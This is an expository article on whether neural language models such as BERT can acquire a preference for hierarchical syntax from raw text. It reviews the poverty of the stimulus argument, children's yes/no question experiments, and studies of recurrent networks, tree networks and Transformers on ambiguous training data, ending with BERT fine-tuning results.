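# Can language models learn hierarchical syntax from text alone?

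## The yes/no question puzzle and the argument for innate grammar

Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and sentences. Many of its rules are hierarchical, meaning that they refer to phrases nested inside other phrases, and a speaker who knew only the order of the words could not apply them. English-speaking children come to follow such rules without grammar lessons. From 1965 onward, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they can do this because they expect hierarchical rules from birth. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2020) presents evidence that a learner with no built-in preference for hierarchical rules may instead acquire one from raw text (ordinary writing without grammatical labels). The learner in the study was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

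The standard example in this dispute is the English yes/no question.

### Two rules that agree on simple sentences

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as *has*, *is* or *does* to the front, so *The zebra does chuckle* becomes *Does the zebra chuckle?* A learner who has seen only pairs like this one could describe them with either of two rules. Move-Main, "front the auxiliary of the main clause", is hierarchical because the learner has to know which words make up the main clause. Move-First, "front the first auxiliary", is linear because it depends only on word order. Both rules front *does* in the zebra sentence because it has only one auxiliary.

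The rules come apart when the subject contains a clause of its own. Warstadt (2022), in *What Neural Networks Can Teach Us About Language Acquisition*, a talk given in Marseille, used the sentence *The man who has gone has seen the cat*. With brackets around the phrases that matter, the two derivations look like this:

```
Statement:    [The man [who has gone]] has [seen the cat]
Move-Main:    Has [the man [who has gone]] __ [seen the cat]?
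Move-First:   Has [the man [who __ gone]] has [seen the cat]?
```

The subject of the sentence is the whole phrase *the man who has gone*. The first *has* belongs to the relative clause *who has gone*, which describes the man, and the second *has* is the auxiliary of the main clause. Move-Main fronts the second *has* and gives a good English question. Move-First fronts the first *has*, which leaves *who gone* behind and gives a string that English speakers reject.

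Like Move-First, the linear rule "front the last auxiliary" fits simple sentences, and it also gets the sentence about the man right. But Crain and Nakayama (1987) pointed out in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* that it fails on *The dog is chasing the cat that is running*, where it would produce *Is the dog is chasing the cat that running?* A learner therefore needs more than one kind of complex sentence to rule out the linear rules one by one, whereas Move-Main works for all these sentences.

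### The poverty of the stimulus argument

Chomsky's case for innateness goes by the name of the poverty of the stimulus argument, the "stimulus" being the language a child hears. Warstadt and Bowman set it out as three premises and a conclusion, which run as follows in slightly shortened form:

1. People form hypotheses about the grammar of their language either from innate biases or by learning from data.
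2. Learners choose hierarchical hypotheses over linear ones that are just as simple.
3. The raw input that learners receive favours neither the hierarchical hypothesis nor the linear one.

Conclusion: learners do not get their preference for hierarchical rules from the input, so it is innate.

The preference in the second premise is an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to choose one rule over others that fit its data equally well. Much of the later work with language models depends on the fact that a learner can acquire such a bias from earlier experience, although people often think of it as a fixed property of the learner.

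Warstadt and Bowman accept that the conclusion follows from the premises. They regard the first premise as true by definition and the second as well established in linguistics. The dispute is over the third premise, which they call the "impoverishment assumption".

Even if all three premises hold, the argument does not establish linguistic nativism, the position it is usually used to support. Linguistic nativism holds that people are born with biases specific to language, whereas empiricism holds that general learning abilities and the input are enough to learn one. The argument does not exclude the possibility that an innate preference for hierarchical structure is a general one that also serves vision or planning.

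Child language researchers still disagree about whether children need innate grammatical knowledge. Lidz, Waxman and Freedman (2003) described the traditional Chomskyan view that the input falls far short of determining the adult grammar, so the learner's own mental structure must supply the rest. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, reviewed the case for innate grammatical knowledge in five areas, including the preference for hierarchical rules, and concluded that such knowledge does not help explain how children learn. Pearl, in *Building Theories of Acquisition Using Quantitative Approaches*, takes an intermediate position. Pearl concludes from mathematical and computational work that children do need some restrictions on the hypotheses they consider, though perhaps not the restrictions linguists first proposed.

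Critics can attack the third premise in two ways. One is to look for direct evidence, meaning sentences of the relevant construction that the correct rule allows and a rival rule forbids. For example, *Has the man who has gone seen the cat?* is direct evidence for Move-Main against Move-First. How often children hear such questions is disputed, but Crain and Nakayama raised a difficulty that would remain even if children heard plenty. A child who had already adopted Move-First could take the new question as a second way of asking and keep both rules. Adults rarely correct grammar, and children mostly ignore them when they do. Overgeneralizations such as *Who deaded my kitty cat?* begin at about three and last until at least seven, so if children ever adopted Move-First, one would expect to hear its errors for years.

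The other objection is that sentences other than yes/no questions give indirect evidence for a hierarchical analysis of the language. Warstadt gave several examples. The string *the man who was here this afternoon* can answer a question on its own. It can join with a name, as in *John and the man who was here this afternoon are friends*, and the pronoun *he* can replace it. In *The man who saw the cats is here*, the verb is singular to match *man*, although *cats* is closer. In each example a string of words acts as a unit, and a learner who finds such units everywhere has some reason to expect that the question rule will refer to them too.

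Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier formally tested this idea in 2011. Their statistical learner compared several types of grammar on adults' speech to children and favored a phrase-structure grammar over a flat one. Warstadt and Bowman count this against the third premise but note how much help the learner had. Perfors and her colleagues wrote the candidate grammars by hand and labeled the words as nouns, verbs and so on. The result therefore leaves open whether a learner could arrive at a good hierarchical grammar without this help.

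### Children questioning Jabba the Hutt

The second premise is a claim about children, and Crain and Nakayama's experiment is the classic test of it. They worked with thirty children aged from three years and two months to five years and eleven months. One experimenter operated a doll of Jabba the Hutt, a character from *Star Wars*. The other showed the child a picture and gave an instruction such as *Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy*. The instruction keeps the words in the order of a statement, so the child had to do the fronting. Jabba then answered yes or no, and when the answer fitted, the child pretended to feed him. After three easy warm-up sentences came six test sentences, each with a relative clause inside the subject. A child using Move-First would have said *Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?*

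The children produced 168 questions, of which 67 were ungrammatical. The younger fifteen children went wrong 62% of the time and the older fifteen 20% of the time. The errors fell into these types:

| Type of error | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Extra auxiliary | *Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?* | 39 |
| Restart | *Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?* | 15 |
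| Other | | 13 |
| Move-First | *Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?* | 0 |

A control sentence had its relative clause at the end: *The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking*. The children correctly turned it into a question 26 times out of 28, which is also evidence against the rule "front the last auxiliary".

The zero is striking, but the 39 extra auxiliaries make it harder to interpret. Five of the six test sentences contained *is* twice. When a child said *Is the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse is happy?*, the first *is* might have been copied from the main clause, or from the relative clause, in which case it would break the hierarchical rule. It might also have been a general question marker the child added to the front, like French *est-ce que*. After a second experiment to find the source of these errors, Crain and Nakayama attributed them to the effort of producing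 long sentences, since both age groups had trouble with the same items and did well on the easier ones.

They also left open an alternative that the psychologist Steven Pinker had suggested to them. Relative clauses often carry information the listener already has. A child who avoided moving words out of such background clauses would have asked the same questions as a child who knew Move-Main.

There is a larger gap in the argument about innateness. The youngest child in the study was over three and had already heard millions of words. The experiment is good evidence about which rule children use at that age, but it cannot show whether they were born preferring that rule or learned to prefer it from what they heard. Finding out would require controlling all of a learner's language input, which is unethical with a child but possible with a language model.

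### What a language model learns from

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to any string of words. Current ones are neural networks, programs whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the simplest kind of training, the network receives a stretch of ordinary text and predicts the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word a little more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. Nobody has to mark the nouns or the clauses, because the correct next word is already in the text. BERT and its successor RoBERTa train on a variant of this task, predicting hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides.

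This kind of learning bears on Crain and Nakayama's worry about unlearning. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so raising the probability of the words that occur lowers the probability of the others. A form that Move-First predicts but that never appears in the text therefore becomes less probable without anyone correcting it.

It is debatable whether these networks start without relevant biases. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) call the biases of the Transformer, the network design behind BERT, very weak, because a Transformer can in principle approximate any mapping from one sequence to another and the same design also works on images and protein sequences. They also mention Marco Baroni's objection that the inductive biases of neural networks are too strong for them to tell us much about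 how people acquire language.

### Scoring minimal pairs

A language model of this kind gives no verdicts on grammar, only probabilities, so researchers compare the probabilities of two sentences. A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model is correct on the pair if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. For a model that reads from left to right, the probability of a sentence W is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

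P(W) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim* have the same first two factors, which cancel out. The outcome then depends on how probable *annoy* and *annoys* are after *The cats*, and on how probable *Tim* is after each verb.

BERT and RoBERTa do not read from left to right, so researchers hide each word in turn, record the probability the model gives it based on all the others, and multiply the results. In the ungrammatical sentence, the mismatch can now lower the score twice, once when the model predicts *annoys* next to *cats* and again when it predicts *cats* next to *annoys*. The product, usually called a pseudo-likelihood, is not a true sentence probability, but it allows the same comparison.

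Both methods need closely matched pairs, because long sentences and sentences with rare words get low probabilities whether or not they are grammatical. A second advantage is that the model needs no further training for the test, so any sensitivity to grammar must come from the raw text or the design of the network.

The largest early collection of this kind is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) used templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words to generate 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types. The types fall into twelve categories, including subject-verb agreement, the reference of pronouns such as *himself*, and limits on where a question word can come from. None of the categories covers yes/no questions, so tests of Move-Main need their own pairs.

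Twenty people judged a sample of each type to check the labels. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judges agreed 88.6% of the time. The best model of 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2, scored 81.5%, where guessing would score 50%.

BLiMP scores need careful interpretation. Warstadt and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous four and so cannot represent a long nested phrase. It scored 61.2% overall and 71.9% on argument structure, which covers which verbs can take which objects. GPT-2's argument structure score was not much higher, at 78.3%. A later critique, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), added that the templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings.

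The implausible meanings matter less, since both sentences in a pair are equally odd. The lack of variety is a more serious problem for the question of hierarchy. In *These casseroles disgust Kayla*, the verb comes right after its subject, so the linear rule "agree with the nearest noun to the left" also gives the right answer. Only pairs with another noun between the subject and verb can distinguish this rule from a hierarchical one.

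### Training on ambiguous data

Minimal pairs show what a model has learned about familiar kinds of sentences, but not which rule it would apply when it has to learn something new. Warstadt and Bowman observe that a model could be sensitive to hierarchical structure and still rely on superficial features when it generalizes. To measure which rule a model applies, they used what papers in this field call the "poverty of the stimulus design". The experimenter trains a learner on data that fit two rules, then tests it on cases where the two rules give different results. Warstadt and Bowman trace the design to a 2006 study of sound patterns by Colin Wilson.

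The design usually has two stages of learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a large body of raw text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a small labelled task, such as sorting sentences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For yes/no questions, Warstadt and Bowman used sentences like these:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | *Has the girl who is waiting fed the dog?* | *Is the girl who waiting has fed the dog?* |
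| Test | *Has the girl fed the dog who is waiting?* | *Is the girl has fed the dog who waiting?* |

The fine-tuning pair comes from the statement *The girl who is waiting has fed the dog*. Its main auxiliary, *has*, is also its last, so the rules "front the main auxiliary" and "front the last auxiliary" assign the same labels. The test pair comes from *The girl has fed the dog who is waiting*, where the main auxiliary is first, so the two rules assign opposite labels.

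A model that labels the test pair correctly has applied the hierarchical rule to new sentences where the linear rule gives a different answer. Since the fine-tuning labels favoured neither rule, the model's preference for the hierarchical rule must come from the network's design or from pretraining. Comparing models with more and less pretraining can distinguish these two sources.

The design tests for only two rules, which is a weakness because the model may be following a third. In the table above, both acceptable questions contain *who is* and both unacceptable ones contain *who waiting*. A model could therefore get all four right by checking for an auxiliary after *who*, without identifying the main clause. That check is a surface rule, meaning one that needs only visible properties of the string, such as its length or the presence of a particular word. Linear rules are also surface rules.

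Warstadt and Bowman blocked this shortcut by adding acceptable questions like *Has the girl who waited fed the dog?* They concede that no experimenter can block every shortcut. A good result is therefore evidence only against the linear rule being tested, and showing a general hierarchical bias requires consistent results across several unrelated constructions.

### How many words each learner gets

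Children and the best-known models learn from very different amounts of language. Warstadt and Bowman collected estimates of how much children hear in their 2022 chapter. The estimate from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's study of American homes is 3 to 11 million words a year, counting all speech in the home. The estimate from a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues is about 2 to 7 million. At those rates, a child hears roughly 10 to 50 million words by age five.

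| Learner | Words of input |
|---|---|
| Child by age five | roughly 10 to 50 million |
| Child by puberty | tens of millions, up to about 100 million |
| BERT (2018) | about 3.3 billion |
| RoBERTa (2019) | about 30 billion |

BERT trained on about 33 times as many words as the highest estimate for a whole childhood, and RoBERTa on about 300 times as many. At the same yearly rates, the youngest children who questioned Jabba had heard somewhere between 6 and 35 million words, so RoBERTa trained on at least 850 times as many.

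The input to models and the input to children also differ in quality, and neither has a clear advantage. Models read text, much of it edited, with spaces and punctuation that mark off words and sentences. Children hear speech, whose melody and pauses carry some information about phrases, and they can see what people are talking about and get replies.

How far results from models apply to children depends partly on how many words the models were trained on. If a model learns a hierarchical preference from 30 billion words, then that much text contains enough evidence for one, contrary to the third premise. The language a child encounters might still contain too little. Testing that requires models trained on as many words as a child encounters, either the 10 to 50 million of the first five years or at most the 100 million of a whole childhood.

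## Networks trained from scratch on ambiguous questions

One way to test whether a network's design makes it prefer hierarchical rules is to leave out pretraining. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 1,200 small networks from scratch on a tiny artificial version of English in which every training question fitted both Move-Main and Move-First.

### A miniature English

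The artificial language has 66 words. Each noun can carry one prepositional phrase or one relative clause, and relative clauses never contain further relative clauses. A code word at the end of each statement marks whether the network has to copy it or turn it into a question. The 120,000 training examples cover every combination of sentence and task except one:

| Statement | Copying | Forming a question |
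|---|---|---|
| *the newt can confuse my yak* | training | training |
| *the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep* | training | training |
| *the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak* | training | test only |

The questions left out of training are the direct evidence for Move-Main. The network is still trained to copy statements with a relative clause inside the subject, because otherwise it might treat such subjects as impossible.

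All the networks were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. An encoder reads the statement, and a decoder writes the output, starting from the encoder's last state. McCoy and colleagues compared three formulas for updating the state, known as the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). They built each with and without attention, which lets the decoder consult the encoder's earlier states. They trained many copies of each design with different random seeds, which determine a network's initial weights.

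Five of the six designs got over 94% of ordinary test sentences exactly right. On the withheld questions, even the best design got only about 13% exactly right, and its mistakes were often repeated or confused words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored first-word accuracy, the share of questions that begin with the auxiliary of the main clause. They tested only statements with two different auxiliaries, so a network that follows Move-Main scores 100% and one that follows Move-First scores 0%. Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary. Scores also varied with the random seed. Most LSTMs with attention scored low, but one was nearly perfect.

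First-word accuracy is a lenient measure because it ignores errors in the rest of the question. In 21% of its outputs, the GRU with attention fronted the main auxiliary but also left it in its original position, much as children did in Crain and Nakayama's experiment. In another 24%, it fronted the main auxiliary but deleted the one in the relative clause, as in *could his newt who giggle could swim*, an error none of those children made. Only 3% of the outputs fronted the main auxiliary and deleted it from its original position, as English requires.

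The 2018 study also contains an early sign that indirect evidence helps. One version of the language used the auxiliaries *can*, *could*, *will* and *would*, which never change form. The other used *do*, *does* and their negatives, which agree with the subject, so a plural subject takes *do* even when a singular noun is closer to the verb. All six network designs moved the main auxiliary to the front more often after training on the version with agreement.

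In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) then tested whether any of these preferences was general, using a 75-word language with agreement. They distinguished location-based attention, which selects positions without using their contents, from content-based attention, which takes the contents into account. The table gives median first-word accuracy over 100 seeds.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
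|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These features have no obvious connection with grammar, yet changing one of them could reverse the rule a network learned. Individual SRNs with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17% to 90%. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs to the range of values their states can hold. A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, but an LSTM's can grow without limit, which lets it count words and so makes a rule about word order easier to learn. When they bounded the LSTM's state, its median score rose from 5% to 43%, and when they removed the bound from the GRU, its median fell from 78% to 54%.

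A second task showed that none of these networks had a general hierarchical bias. The network had to change sentences from past to present tense, turning *my zebra by the yaks swam* into *my zebra by the yaks swims*. The training data also fitted a linear rule, "agree with the most recent noun", which gives *swim*. Every recurrent design that had learned the task followed the linear rule, with medians between 0% and 4%, including the GRU and SRN versions that had preferred Move-Main for questions.

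### Networks that receive the correct tree

McCoy and colleagues next tried networks with hierarchy built in. The Ordered Neurons LSTM, which can form its own implicit trees, scored only 5% on each task. A tree network worked. Its encoder merges the numbers for *my* and *yak* into numbers for the phrase *my yak*, then keeps merging phrases until one list of numbers represents the whole sentence. Its decoder reverses the process, splitting that list into two parts and then splitting those until it reaches single words. The experimenters supplied the correct tree for both the input and the output.

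Two control experiments separated the effect of tree-shaped computation from the effect of the information in the trees. In one, a tree network received trees that always branched to the right, regardless of the sentence's phrases. In the other, an ordinary GRU received text with brackets marking the correct phrases.

| Network (none has attention) | Questions: main auxiliary first | Tense: verb agrees with subject |
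|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRU | 1% | 4% |
| Ordinary GRU, correct brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network, right-branching trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

This pattern probably arises because the main auxiliary in a correct tree is the same number of steps from the top however long the subject is, so Move-Main becomes a rule about a fixed place in the tree. In a tree that always branches right, a word's depth is its position in the sentence, so the tree adds no information beyond word order. Brackets contain the right information, but a network that reads them as extra symbols has to learn how to use them.

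When McCoy and colleagues trained tree networks on data that clearly followed Move-First, the networks learned that rule perfectly, even though they were given the correct trees. The trees therefore provide an inductive bias that contrary data can override. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the human preference probably requires explicit reference to hierarchical structure, including some bias about which trees to build. They allowed that children might get their first trees from the melody of speech or from meaning. Their successful network was given the correct trees, but no child is, and working out the phrases of a language is a large part of learning it.

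Children also learn many constructions at once, and clear evidence about one might shape how they learn another. Mulligan, Frank and Linzen tested this in *Structure Here, Bias There* by training networks on several transformations together. McCoy and colleagues had made a first attempt in 2020, training a GRU to form questions and change tense, with ambiguous data for one task and clearly hierarchical data for the other. With clear tense data, question accuracy was still at most 9%. Clear question data raised tense accuracy to 99%, but only when both tasks used auxiliaries such as *do*. That gain was probably spurious, because the copied statements in the question data already contained verbs that agreed with distant subjects.

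### Transformers and longer training

Transformers, the design behind BERT, did no better at first. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained small ones on the question task and got a median first-word accuracy of 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds. The best recurrent design in their comparison reached 32.9%. The Transformers also followed the linear rule on two added tasks with the same logic. One required the network to insert *not* into the main clause of sentences such as *Because the cat will swim the bird will sing*. The other required it to work out that *himself* in *The boy by the king sees himself* refers to the boy. Petty and Frank inferred that large Transformers succeed at grammar mainly because of their enormous training sets.

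Petty and Frank had stopped training once accuracy on ordinary sentences no longer improved, which is standard practice. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, continued for 300,000 training steps, far beyond that point. Average accuracy on questions rose from under 40% at the usual stopping point to a little under 90% by the end, and accuracy on tense rose from under 50% to a little under 80%. They called the delayed improvement structural grokking, naming it after an earlier finding that networks can begin to solve new arithmetic problems long after mastering the ones in their training data.

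Depth also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained Transformers with two to ten layers, using ten seeds for each depth, and those of intermediate depth succeeded most often. Earlier studies had used one to three layers or twelve. To explain the difference, Murty and colleagues measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate each network. This score was highest at the depth that generalized best, while two other properties linked to grokking did not distinguish that depth from the others. The score does not fully explain success, however, because even the networks that failed came to resemble trees close to the correct parse.

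### Predicting every word

Murty and colleagues had changed the training task as well as the length of training. Petty and Frank's networks learned only to produce the output from a given statement, whereas those of Murty and colleagues were language models, trained to predict every word of a single string containing the statement, the code word and the question. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this difference mattered.

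They trained Transformers with five objectives, an objective being the task on which training scores a network:

- Language modelling scores the prediction of every word, including those of the statement.
- Sequence-to-sequence training scores only the output, which a separate decoder writes.
- Prefix language modelling also scores only the output, but uses a single network.
- Classification scores only the choice of auxiliary, or of the equivalent word in other tasks.
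- Cloze completion scores only the filling of blanks where such words might go.

The tasks were English questions, German questions, passives, tense and simple agreement, where the network continues *my zebra by the yaks* with the right verb form. Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test sentences, but only training on language modelling gave high accuracy on the withheld sentences in all five tasks. Language modelling averaged about 75% over five seeds on English questions and tense, and some seeds reached 100%. A GRU also switched to the hierarchical rule for questions when Ahuja and colleagues trained it as a language model. The recurrent networks of 2018 and 2020 may therefore have failed partly because of their training objective.

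Two results qualify this conclusion. Prefix language modelling matched full language modelling on German questions and passives in some settings, and with twelve layers three of its five seeds were perfect on English questions, so including the statement in the training loss is not always necessary. Sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense, but the first noun in that data set is always the subject of the main verb, so a network could succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun. The network's internal states supported this explanation, since a word's category, such as singular noun, could not be identified from them, whereas it could be identified from the language model's states 99% of the time.

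The benefit of predicting every word probably comes from the copied statements. A network that only has to copy *the newts who don't fly do see my yak* can reproduce *do* without linking it to its plural subject, *newts*. A language model has to predict *do* before seeing it, and keeping track of the subject helps.

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for both rules inside one network. They switched off selected attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and left everything else unchanged. In a network that applied the hierarchical rule to only 30% of test questions, one choice of heads to switch off left a set that applied the rule to 100%, and another left a set that applied it to 0%. With the same procedure, they found neither rule in untrained networks. Both sets of heads remained through most of training, even as the whole network increasingly applied the hierarchical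 rule. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the set that applied the linear rule.

### How a hierarchical grammar can be the simpler description

Move-First looks simpler than Move-Main because it requires no phrases. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this comparison leaves out most of the task. A language model has to account for the whole string, and a grammar that describes all of it may be smaller if it uses phrases. They tested the idea with the method that Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier had applied to speech to children. It scores a grammar G on data D by Bayes' rule:

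P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

The likelihood, P(D | G), is high if the grammar generates the observed sentences and few others. The prior, P(G), is high if the grammar is small. With Ahuja and colleagues' main setting, each additional symbol, such as "noun phrase", at least halves the prior, and each additional rule lowers it further.

They wrote two grammars for the simple agreement task. The hierarchical one is a context-free grammar, whose rules can divide a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. The linear one is a regular grammar, which produces a sentence from left to right and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. Each grammar generates 180 sentence types, where a type is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The 120 types that both grammars generate formed the ambiguous data.

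A context-free grammar can be smaller because it can define noun phrases once and use the definition for both subjects and objects. A regular grammar has to repeat the definition, because a noun phrase at the start of a sentence must be followed by a verb, while one at the end must be followed by nothing. The hierarchical grammar needed 25 symbols and 38 rules, and the linear one needed 41 symbols and 63 rules.

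For comparison, Ahuja and colleagues scored a "flat" grammar that lists the observed sentence types and a "one-state" grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other. They repeated the scoring on a smaller data set of 12 sentence types without relative clauses. The scores below are logarithms, so the prior and the likelihood add up to the total, and the total closest to zero is best.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
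|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better, but the penalty for its larger size far outweighs that advantage. With 12 types, there is little structure to reuse, and the one-state grammar scores best. Transformers followed the same pattern. Those trained on the 120 types chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time, while those trained on the 12 types did so about half the time, which amounts to no preference.

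This is a correlation across two data sets, and Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that the networks contain such grammars. The size of the advantage also depends on how the grammars are written, since an automatic search for more compact versions reduced the hierarchical lead on the 120 types from 229 to 67. On the 12 types the hierarchical grammar still beat the linear one, so the account predicts the networks' lack of preference only because the comparison includes the one-state grammar.

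### The sentences that tip the balance

If reusable structure favours the hierarchical grammar, the kinds of sentence in the training data should determine which rule a network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* by keeping the ambiguous questions fixed and varying the statements that the network copied. Some statements were right-branching, with any relative clause at the end, as in *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait*. Others were centre-embedded, with the clause between the subject and its verb, as in *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*.

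Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to predict the verb's form. In a right-branching sentence the verb closely follows its subject, so a model can predict the form by looking back only a word or so. A centre-embedded clause separates the two by a varying number of words and contains its own verb, so the model has to track two subject-verb pairs, which a tree does more economically.

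Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made hierarchical generalization much less likely. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, the networks consistently followed Move-First. When Qin and colleagues removed the remaining centre-embedded statements, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing among four auxiliaries. This suggests that the network had learned neither rule.

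The number of different sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements also mattered. With fewer than five, networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen, while with 50 or more they applied it generally. Between about 5 and 20, their accuracy on the withheld questions swung during training, even though ordinary accuracy stayed perfect. Mixing the two kinds of sentence caused similar swings.

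In the mixing experiments, every run that settled ended at 100% or 0%. An average such as 75% can therefore include both networks that have adopted Move-Main and networks that have not settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to the same competition between rules. They argue that a network learns the hierarchical rule late when its data support both rules, and learns a rule directly when the data favour it.

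The networks never saw a question with a relative clause inside its subject, yet they formed such questions with the right auxiliary if they had been trained to predict enough statements with subjects of that kind. They learned from indirect evidence to make a choice that Chomsky's poverty of the stimulus argument attributes to an innate preference, although the language they learned was artificial.

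### Limits of a 70-word language

All these languages have fewer than 80 words, and their sentences come from a few rules that the experimenters wrote. The experimenters therefore know exactly which evidence each network received, but they also chose how often each structure occurs. If a change of 1% can alter the outcome, the result for real English depends on how common centre-embedded clauses are in what a learner encounters, and on many other constructions that the miniature languages leave out. McCoy and colleagues warned in 2018 that their results might not extend to the language children hear, and planned to replace the artificial sentences with speech addressed to children.

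Experiments with miniature languages can show that a network is able to learn a hierarchical rule from suitable evidence, but English may provide such evidence even if the network fails on the miniature language. In *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022), Aaron Mueller and colleagues found that models pretrained on natural text generally transformed sentences hierarchically, while those trained from scratch relied mainly on word order.

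## BERT's choice between structural and linear rules

In 2020, two years before *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Warstadt and Bowman tested whether BERT prefers hierarchical rules, which they call structural. They fine-tuned it on examples that fit both a structural and a linear rule, then tested which rule it had chosen. This task was easier than writing a question, because BERT only had to sort sentences into two classes. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 made no errors judging such questions in English or Norwegian, but that study did not test which rule a model chooses after this kind of fine-tuning.

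### Four tasks

Warstadt and Bowman ran the experiment on four points of English grammar. For questions, the linear alternative to Move-Main was "front the last auxiliary" rather than the Move-First rule of the classic debate, which fine-tuning sentences such as *Has the man who is going seen the cat?* contradict.

The other three tasks used sentences like these:

| Task | Label | Fine-tuning | Test |
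|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | acceptable | *The boy that admires himself writes to nurses* | *The boy that admires nurses writes to himself* |
| | unacceptable | *The boy that admires themselves writes to nurses* | *The boy that admires nurses writes to themselves* |
| *Any* | acceptable | *Girls who fed the horses won't ride any ponies* | *Girls who won't feed any horses ride the ponies* |
| | unacceptable | *Girls who fed any horses won't ride the ponies* | *Girls who won't feed the horses ride any ponies* |
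| Embedded tense | past | *The cook who baked pies thanked a guest* | *The cook thanked a guest who baked pies* |
| | present | *The cook who bakes pies thanked a guest* | *The cook thanked a guest who bakes pies* |

A reflexive pronoun such as *himself* needs a matching noun phrase that c-commands it. A phrase c-commands everything inside the phrase it combines with. In *The boy that admires nurses writes to himself*, the subject combines with *writes to himself*, so *himself* can refer to the boy. In *The boy that admires nurses writes to themselves*, *nurses* is inside the subject, so it does not c-command *themselves*. The linear rule requires only that a matching noun come somewhere before the pronoun. It gets the fine-tuning pair right but accepts both test sentences.

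*Any* is a negative polarity item, a word that normally needs a negation or something similar. For example, *Mary hasn't eaten any cookies* is good English, but *Mary has eaten any cookies* is not. Roughly, the negation has to c-command *any*, whereas the linear rule requires only that the negation come before it. The linear rule also accepts both test sentences.

In the tense task, every sentence is grammatical, and BERT has to classify the verb in the relative clause as past or present. That verb is always the first verb in the fine-tuning sentences and the second in the test sentences, so a model that had learned to check the first verb would fail.

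The tense task matters because BERT cannot have learned its classification in pretraining, since ordinary text doesn't label sentences by the tense of their embedded verbs. Warstadt and Bowman also considered the structural and linear rules for this task equally arbitrary. The labels in the other three tasks follow acceptability, which BERT had already learned something about in pretraining. It could have passed those tests by using what it had learned about English questions or pronouns, without drawing any new generalization from the fine-tuning data.

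### Twenty runs of each task

Warstadt and Bowman generated the sentences from templates and a vocabulary of more than 1,000 items. Each task had separate sets of 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, monitoring progress and testing. They added a classification layer to BERT-Large, the larger of the original BERT models, and trained both together for up to four passes through the data.

They repeated this 20 times per task, changing only the random starting weights of the new layer. The spread between runs measures how stable the fine-tuning was, but not how much a second BERT, pretrained from scratch, would have differed from the first.

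The score is the share of test pairs in which BERT labelled both sentences correctly. There are four ways to label a pair, so guessing would score 25% on average. A run that always followed the linear rule would score 0%.

| Task | Median of 20 runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | above 99% | every run above 99% (above 95% in another version of the paper) |
| Reflexives | above 92% | best above 99%, some near half |
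| Embedded tense | above 99% | two runs between 75% and 90% |
| *Any* | about 0% | best 32% |

On new sentences built like the fine-tuning ones, accuracy was above 90% in every task, so BERT had learned all four.

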